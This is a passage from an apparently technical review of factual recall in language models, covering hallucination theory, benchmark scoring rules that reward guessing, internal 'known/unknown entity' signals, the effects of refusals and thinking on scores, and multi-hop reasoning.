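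The theorem also does not predict an error rate for any actual model, because the 20% is only an illustration. Kalai and Vempala mention two reasons the true rate may be substantial. First, developers remove duplicates from their training text, which could turn three copied database entries about a footballer into one. Second, when mentions follow a power law, the share of subjects that appear exactly once often stays about the same as a collection grows.

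Miao and Kearns (2025), cited by Kalai and colleagues, have since studied the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination together empirically. Some of Li's results also fit the theory. Models gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of questions about founding years, but to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. Li attributes this to the fact that any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess for a year. Capitals are probably also better known, which would explain part of the difference.

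The bound's most important limit is that it constrains only calibrated models. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a developer then trains the model to reply "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday does not appear in that text. In the example, those people account for about 20% of the questions. The model now makes fewer errors but predicts the training text less well, because on these questions it puts nearly all its probability on a reply that never occurs there. As a result, δ rises to about 0.20 and the bound falls below zero.

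Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Despite the title of the 2024 paper, neither paper claims that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem applies to base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training.

### Grading that rewards guesses

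Post-training can teach a model to decline, but DeepSeek-V3 kept guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will average about three right answers and 997 false ones, and it will rank above a model that declines them all.

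"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests in areas such as mathematics, programming and science, and finds that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The exception, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale, but the paper suggests that it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. These are the average points for answering at different levels of confidence:

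| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% confident should answer when the threshold is 0.75 and decline when it is 0.9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3.

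The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In the earlier invented example of a 1,000-question test, model A got 500 right and 400 wrong, and model B got 450 right and 100 wrong. A wins if there is no penalty for wrong answers. B wins by 350 points to 100 if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and by 150 to −700 if each loses 3.

Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the most popular tests, because a separate hallucination test helps little if all the others still reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, so that a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold is secret, developers have to pick one level of caution, which will suit some tests and not others.

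The argument about incentives is plausible, but it rests on a survey of tests, not on an experiment in which a change in grading led developers to train models differently. Models also differ enormously in how much they guess, even though their developers compete on many of the same tests. On the three most obscure levels of his test, Li calculated what share of the replies that weren't right were wrong answers rather than refusals:

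| Models | Wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Anthropic's Claude models | 11% on average |
| OpenAI's small GPT-5 models (mini and nano) | 3–4% |

GPT-4.1 mini almost always guessed, while GPT-5 mini almost never did. Grading may encourage developers to let models guess, but it evidently doesn't force them to.

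### Signals for known and unknown names

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. These directions often correspond to recognisable concepts.

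"Do I Know This Entity?" tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The study left out the names in between. It then searched for directions in the models' internal states that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories.

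The best "known" and "unknown" directions were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the "known" direction became active for LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", while the "unknown" direction became active for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" direction was active more often for these songs, and the "known" direction less often.

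These directions also affect whether a model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the post-trained version of the smaller model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and also declined one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

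The researchers added vectors about twice as long as the ones already there. Such a crude change could cause refusals in a way that doesn't happen in normal use. A further test is more convincing because it added no vectors. The researchers instead changed the model's parameters so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals became much rarer.

The researchers found these directions in the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing signal. The signal also affects recall. When the "unknown" direction is strong, the attention layers that normally fetch facts about a name attend less to that name.

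However, a signal that the model recognises a name is a poor guide to whether it can recall a particular fact about that person. A model might easily recognise Peder Nyholt, the invented footballer, from 190 match reports and squad lists without having learned his birthday. If recognising his name suppresses the refusal, the model will make up a date.

Something like this may have happened when Li asked GPT-4o about Hackergame, an annual computer-security contest at a Chinese university. The model recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. Similarly, when Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but got the title and year wrong. Neither Li nor Kalai and colleagues looked inside the model in these cases, so the link to the name signal is a guess.

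The signal can also wrongly mark a recognisable name as unknown. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" direction, although most readers would know it meant Michael Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the answer rather than the name. In a post-trained Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they found a direction that tends to be active in text about undisclosed or unknown information. Just before the model answered a question, this direction was typically more active if the answer was going to be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, its activity would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The model had answered all of these questions, so it did not make full use of this signal. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes"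 even for unknown names.

### PersonQA and AA-Omniscience

OpenAI uses a test called PersonQA to measure how often models make things up about people. It describes the test as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, reproduced the results for three models and noted that he could find no further details about the test.

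| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both rates are shares of all the questions, and that the remainder is mostly refusals. On that reading, o3 got 12 points more right than the older o1, but also 17 points more wrong. When it answered, o3 was right 64% of the time, against 75% for o1. If each error deducted one point, o1 would beat o3 by 31 to 26. The news site Techzine reports OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones, for reasons OpenAI did not yet understand. Techzine also gives a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5, but without the accuracy it is hard to tell whether that model knew more than o1 or just guessed more.

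These are all old models now. AA-Omniscience, the test by Artificial Analysis, covers current ones, though its questions are about professional and academic subjects rather than people's lives. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the instructions tell a model to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. Its net score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

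where c answers are right, i are wrong and p are partly right, and the model declines a questions. This is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5.

When the test launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly. Although the instructions told it to decline when unsure, it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about half of all questions, for a net score of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the highest score, 4.8, because it gave wrong answers to only about 31% of all questions.

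The leading model at launch thus gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 on a harder version of the test, giving between six and seven right answers for each wrong one. But it still answers about one question in eight wrongly when it could have declined.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a net score also has a weakness, since a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

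Declining to answer is an even easier way to lower the test's hallucination rate, which is measured only over the questions a model did not get right. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis page, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it probably recalls few of the facts and declines most of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. This weighting can lower a strong model's rating when it answers more questions correctly. For example, a model might give 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 refusals, which is close to the results for Claude Fable 5.2. If it replaced 100 of the refusals with right answers, its accuracy would rise by 3.3 points. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to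 68%, because the same 360 errors would be a larger share of the questions it did not get right. Its overall rating would fall by about 0.2 points, although its net score would rise by 3.3.

### Refusals that look like forgetting

Scores that ignore the difference between a refusal and an error have the opposite problem: they make cautious models look ignorant. In Li's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus models scored lower with each release after version 4.6. These are the scores without thinking, and the sizes that Li's method infers from them:

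| Model | Score | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Opus's estimated size fell by more than 80% over two releases, but Li again attributes most of the decline to refusals. The test encourages refusals because every question about a researcher includes an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know who the person is, but such answers receive no points.

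Caution alone could produce such a gap. Suppose two models have memorised the same facts, and on 200 of 1,000 questions both have a 55% chance of being right. One model answers all 200 and gets 110 right, while the other declines to answer them. Their scores differ by 11 percentage points, almost the same as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, the lead would shrink to 2 percentage points, and if each subtracted two, the cautious model would be ahead.

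Li reports that even a mild penalty for errors largely reverses the decline in the Opus scores. This confirms that the newer models make fewer errors, but it doesn't show that they still have the facts memorised, because a model that had lost those facts and declined to answer would also benefit from the penalty.

The newer models may have stored somewhat different facts. Models that share most of their training often make the same mistakes, so Li compared the wrong answers of successive versions. On the 15 obscure questions that both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 got wrong, their answers never matched. This suggests that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 from scratch instead of only giving Opus 4.6 more post-training, though 15 questions are too few to be sure.

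Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without thinking, and it scored 11 points lower with thinking in Li's test. Li attributes such drops largely to more frequent refusals. The model can't have lost the facts, because switching on thinking doesn't change its parameters.

A simple check for the Opus models would be to ask both versions the same questions again and tell them to guess, as Epoch AI now does on SimpleQA Verified. If the gap nearly disappeared, caution would explain most of it, whether that caution was about privacy or about guessing in general. If Opus 4.8 still scored 10 points lower while answering every question, it would be recalling fewer of the facts.

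## Separating memory from reasoning

Even if a model attempts every question, its wrong answers could come from poor reasoning instead of poor memory. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) broadly describes human reasoning as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. A question about the birthday of the artist Mohammed Racim doesn't require the model to draw a conclusion, only to recall the date, June 24, 1896.

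Closed-book questions can test memory when they are about arbitrary facts and are single-hop, meaning that one stored fact is enough to answer them. The model has almost nothing to deduce, so a wrong answer means that it hasn't stored the fact or can't recall it. A right answer is weaker evidence about memory, because a model can guess some facts, such as a person's nationality.

If this claim is right, models should do well on rare facts once they have the relevant text in front of them. Removing facts from the training text should ruin closed-book scores but leave other abilities intact. Factual scores should rise little as models get better at reasoning, and thinking before answering shouldn't help much. Researchers have tested all four predictions, and only the one about thinking before answering clearly fails.

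### Supplying the missing text

Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for facts with few relevant documents. The models had done worst on the rarest facts from memory, but with the text they did better on rare facts than on common ones, as the human annotators had. Their earlier errors on rare facts evidently came from missing knowledge rather than difficulty understanding the questions.

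This was an easy reading test, since someone had already found the right paragraph. In a more realistic version, a keyword search picked three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models still beat their closed-book scores at every level of rarity, and they no longer did badly on rare facts, although the search was slightly worse at finding them. Neither version shows whether a fact was missing from the parameters or just hard to recall, because the supplied text makes up for either problem.

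Conversely, a model can store facts well but be poor at finding them in the text it is given. In a later part of his series with Li, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Most were linear models, which replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. The linear models matched or beat transformers on standard tests, which depend largely on stored knowledge. But when they had to find someone's birth year among a few short statements mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, every linear model did worse than the transformers of its size.

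### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed facts from the training text. A program replaced names, such as those of people, places and organisations, with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in". Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, but the placeholder changed between documents. A model could therefore follow a story about Obama without learning anything about him. Dates and numbers stayed in the text, and the program missed 10 to 13% of the names.

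The researchers trained models in pairs, one on the ordinary text and one on the anonymised text, and then fine-tuned both on practice questions for each test. For the second model, they also replaced the names in the test questions and passages, and put the real names back into its answers. These are the percentages correct for their largest pair, with 3 billion parameters:

| Test | Passage supplied? | Trained on ordinary text | Trained on anonymised text |
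|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (sentences with a gap) | No | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| LAMA | Yes | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | No | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 22.1 | 26.9 |

The second model had almost no factual memory but read slightly better than the first. It also did better on tests of common sense. For example, it scored 78.5% on questions about how everyday objects behave, while the first model scored 72.3%.

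The near-zero scores are partly inevitable, because nobody can say where "Person74" was born. But for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Cohen and colleagues list the same closed-book average, 2.9%, whether the questions used placeholders or real names. That suggests the model hadn't memorised the facts, although their text discusses this check only for tests that included a passage or other context.

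Replacing only some of the names had a more gradual effect, which is better evidence. The averages below are again for the model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Share of detected names replaced in training | Closed-book average | Average on factual tests with a passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 43.1% |
| Half | 20.9% | 44.5% |
| Three quarters | 9.0% | 47.3% |
| All | 2.9% | 48.1% |

The gains in reading are harder to interpret. Placeholders may simply make answers easier to find, because the model can copy a reserved token instead of spelling out a name. On a test of whether evidence supports a claim, the anonymised model's score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when the researchers left the real names in.

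The ordinary models' closed-book scores are also surprisingly high, given that BART got only 1.5% right when Wang and colleagues tested it on questions from SQuAD in 2021. The two teams probably trained or scored their models very differently, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The models were small and the tests mostly involved reading and common sense, so it is still unclear whether a large model could learn to do mathematics or long deductions equally well without names.

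### Newer models of the same size

If factual questions required much reasoning, then models that reason better should also score higher on them. Li checked this with public models of known size, by fitting the scores on each test to

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

where "months" is the model's release date, counted in months from a fixed starting point. The coefficient c estimates how much models of the same size improve each month:

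| Test | Models | Points gained per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's own factual questions | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 |

At these rates, models of a given size gain about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on reasoning, and about one point a year on Li's factual questions. Gains on exam questions, which need both facts and reasoning, are between the two.

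The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, but Li also analysed the factual questions using 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. According to the Densing Law, a published estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months. If that applied to facts, the gain should have been 1.29 points a month.

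The interval still allows for some progress. A gain of 0.33 points a month is 4 points a year, about as much as from making a model 1.8 times as large. More frequent refusals in newer models could also hide an improvement in memory. And the science scores come from the developers, who may have let newer models think before answering or trained them on similar questions. Even so, a difference of more than tenfold is hard to explain unless the two kinds of test measure largely different abilities.

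### What thinking adds

Switching thinking on and off looks like the cleanest comparison, because the model's parameters stay the same. *Thinking to Recall* finds that thinking helps considerably even on single-hop questions, where it would do little if it were just a way of working things out. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

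They measured the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that is right in 5 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of about 42% and a pass@100 of 100%.

For all three models, pass@k on factual questions (the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct) stayed higher with thinking than without it, and the gap often widened as k grew. In some cases thinking almost doubled pass@k, for example for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. This suggests that thinking does more than make fairly likely answers more likely, because otherwise a model without it would catch up after enough attempts. Earlier studies of mathematics and programming often did find that models caught up in this way, when they compared models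 before and after training to reason.

Some of that gap may have other causes. When the answer is a year, a model that varies its guesses will eventually get it right, so thinking could raise pass@100 just by varying the answers more. Qwen's sampling settings also differed between modes. With thinking on, it chose from the tokens making up the top 95% of the probability, but with thinking off, it chose from only the top 80%, which makes unlikely answers rarer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, had the same settings in both modes and also improved with thinking, including on the first attempt.

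Deduction doesn't seem to explain the gains from thinking. SimpleQA Verified labels 97 of its questions as needing reasoning or several steps, and thinking helped no more on these than on the other 903. The estimate is imprecise with so few complex questions, but a large extra benefit should have been visible.

#### Filler text

To find out how thinking helps, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original, and then had the model answer. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered.

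Meaningless text can help because a transformer uses a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Every extra token gives it another pass through those layers, and later passes can use what earlier ones computed. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Yet its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out. The model also answered correctly after long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

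With its real thinking, the model averaged about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and 57% on EntityQuestions, with a few questions excluded. Filler therefore provided most of the benefit when the model gave a single answer. Over many attempts, real thinking still did clearly better than filler, so its content must matter too.

#### Related facts, true and false

The model's thinking rarely contained a chain of deductions. More often it listed possible answers or recalled facts on the same topic. The researchers extracted these facts and removed any that only repeated the question or directly answered it. With thinking switched off, the model did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given filler of the same length. The gain was smaller but still present when they removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

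One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh when given filler of the same length. This example doesn't test recall alone, because the model may have counted the kings. Questions about someone's spouse are a purer test of recall, and on EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list of related facts worked just as well with far less text.

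Recalled facts can also be false. The researchers checked each fact with a search-enabled model and compared the final answers:

| Facts in the thinking | Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate after false facts against the success rate after correct ones, and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on one test and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates came from as few as ten attempts, which leaves room for random error, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if false facts do no harm. They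 didn't insert false facts into otherwise good thinking, which would have been a direct test.

Keeping only the attempts in which every recalled fact was correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking the facts requires a search engine, so the result would no longer be a closed-book score.

#### Limits to the benefit

Across a wider range of models, thinking helps only a little on average. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking. Scores improved in 18 of the pairs, and the mean gain was 2.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the most, 11 points, probably because of refusals, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, 17.3 points. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer, scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

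Thinking helped most with moderately obscure facts and did not help with the most obscure ones. One would expect this if thinking helps a model recall stored facts, because it has probably stored few of the most obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that thinking mostly recovers facts that a model has already stored.

This makes memory and reasoning harder to separate. Thinking can improve recall without any deduction, so the difference between a model's scores with and without thinking isn't a measure of its reasoning. The score without thinking also understates the model's memory, because it leaves out facts that the model could recall with more computation. A wrong answer about an arbitrary fact still suggests a failure of storage or recall, but the same model might recall the fact if it could think first.

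### Questions that combine facts

Multi-hop questions deliberately mix memory with reasoning. A two-hop question given by Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to

1. recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86;
2. use 86 as the atomic number to look up;
3. recall that element 86 is radon.

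*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) writes such chains as e₁ = r₀(e₀) and e₂ = r₁(e₁). Here e₀ is Tesla, r₀ is "age at death" and e₁ is 86; r₁ is "element with this atomic number" and e₂ is radon. The intermediate answer, e₁, is called the bridge.

If the model can write out its steps, it splits the two-hop question into two single-hop questions and recalls one fact at a time. Without written steps, it must find the bridge entity and use it before producing the first token of its answer.

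A wrong answer to such a question doesn't show whether memory or reasoning failed. Even a model that combines facts perfectly will get only 81% of two-hop questions right if it recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently of the other. Testers therefore also ask for each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which models knew both facts but failed the combined question. In some cases the bridge appeared in the model's internal vectors, but the later layers often didn't use it.

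A right answer can also be misleading, because the model may not have recalled the facts needed to work it out. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but a model might give it because her name often appears near "United States", without recalling that she was born in 1984. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

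Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine two of these facts only if they wrote out the steps. When one fact was invented and the other was real, they sometimes succeeded without writing out the steps. The ability to combine facts thus seems to depend on how a model learned them, and tests with invented facts may understate how well it can combine real ones.

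Newer models are much better at combining real facts. Greenblatt wrote questions from atomic numbers, ages at death, American states, prizewinners and their birthdays, with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

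Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered one three-hop question about the day of the month on which a winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics was born. The year of the prize was given as 1900 plus the atomic number of iodine. Iodine is element 53, Frits Zernike won in 1953, and he was born on July 16.

Filler also raised these scores. When the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler can therefore help a model combine facts as well as recall them, so an improvement doesn't show which of the two the model had struggled with.

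No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion with each extra hop, it would have answered about 19% of these questions correctly. The sharper drop suggests a limit on how many steps it can take in sequence without writing them down, although the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways. Its results are also uncertain because it has no setting that turns thinking off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted a response as wrong if it included visible thinking, but some hidden thinking may have gone undetected.

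In another experiment, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt so that the model did not have to recall them. With the question and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model could evidently follow a chain of lookups when given the facts, but had difficulty recalling facts from its parameters and chaining them at the same time. However, following the tables is easier than most reasoning because the model only has to match identical strings.

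Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Allen-Zhu gave pretrained models three statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and three such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked them to complete a sentence giving Bob's year of birth. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and even models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training didn't reliably beat that. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the statements. Memorised facts couldn't have helped with Bob's birth year, so these errors came from reading the statements or combining them.

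### Which training documents matter

Memory and reasoning also seem to draw on different parts of the training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers.

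The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which would be far too expensive. The researchers used an approximation instead:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document. The symbol ∇ measures how each changes with the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. The product H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how training on the document shifted the parameters, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

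For factual questions, the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one, whose questions were more obscure (such as when the Beinecke Library opened). For mathematical questions, they found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found at least one intermediate step elsewhere in the sample, so documents containing such steps existed but had little influence.

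Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents, while mathematical questions of the same type tended to depend on the same ones, even when the numbers differed. For questions about the slope of a line, the most influential documents often contained the formula for the slope or code to calculate it. The models apparently learned a method from these documents, whereas for a factual question they needed documents about that fact.

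Unexpectedly, for the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it, which spreads the influence over more documents. They add that the difference may be noise.

The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training text, so the models might have relied on rare documents with worked answers that the sample missed. This seems unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The model answered half of the factual questions incorrectly, so the study doesn't trace only successful recall.

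The calculation also covered only the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store most of their facts, and treated attention as fixed. If part of a model's reasoning happens in its attention layers, this method would miss the documents from which the model learned that part. The results are therefore better evidence about how these two models learned facts than about how they learned to reason.
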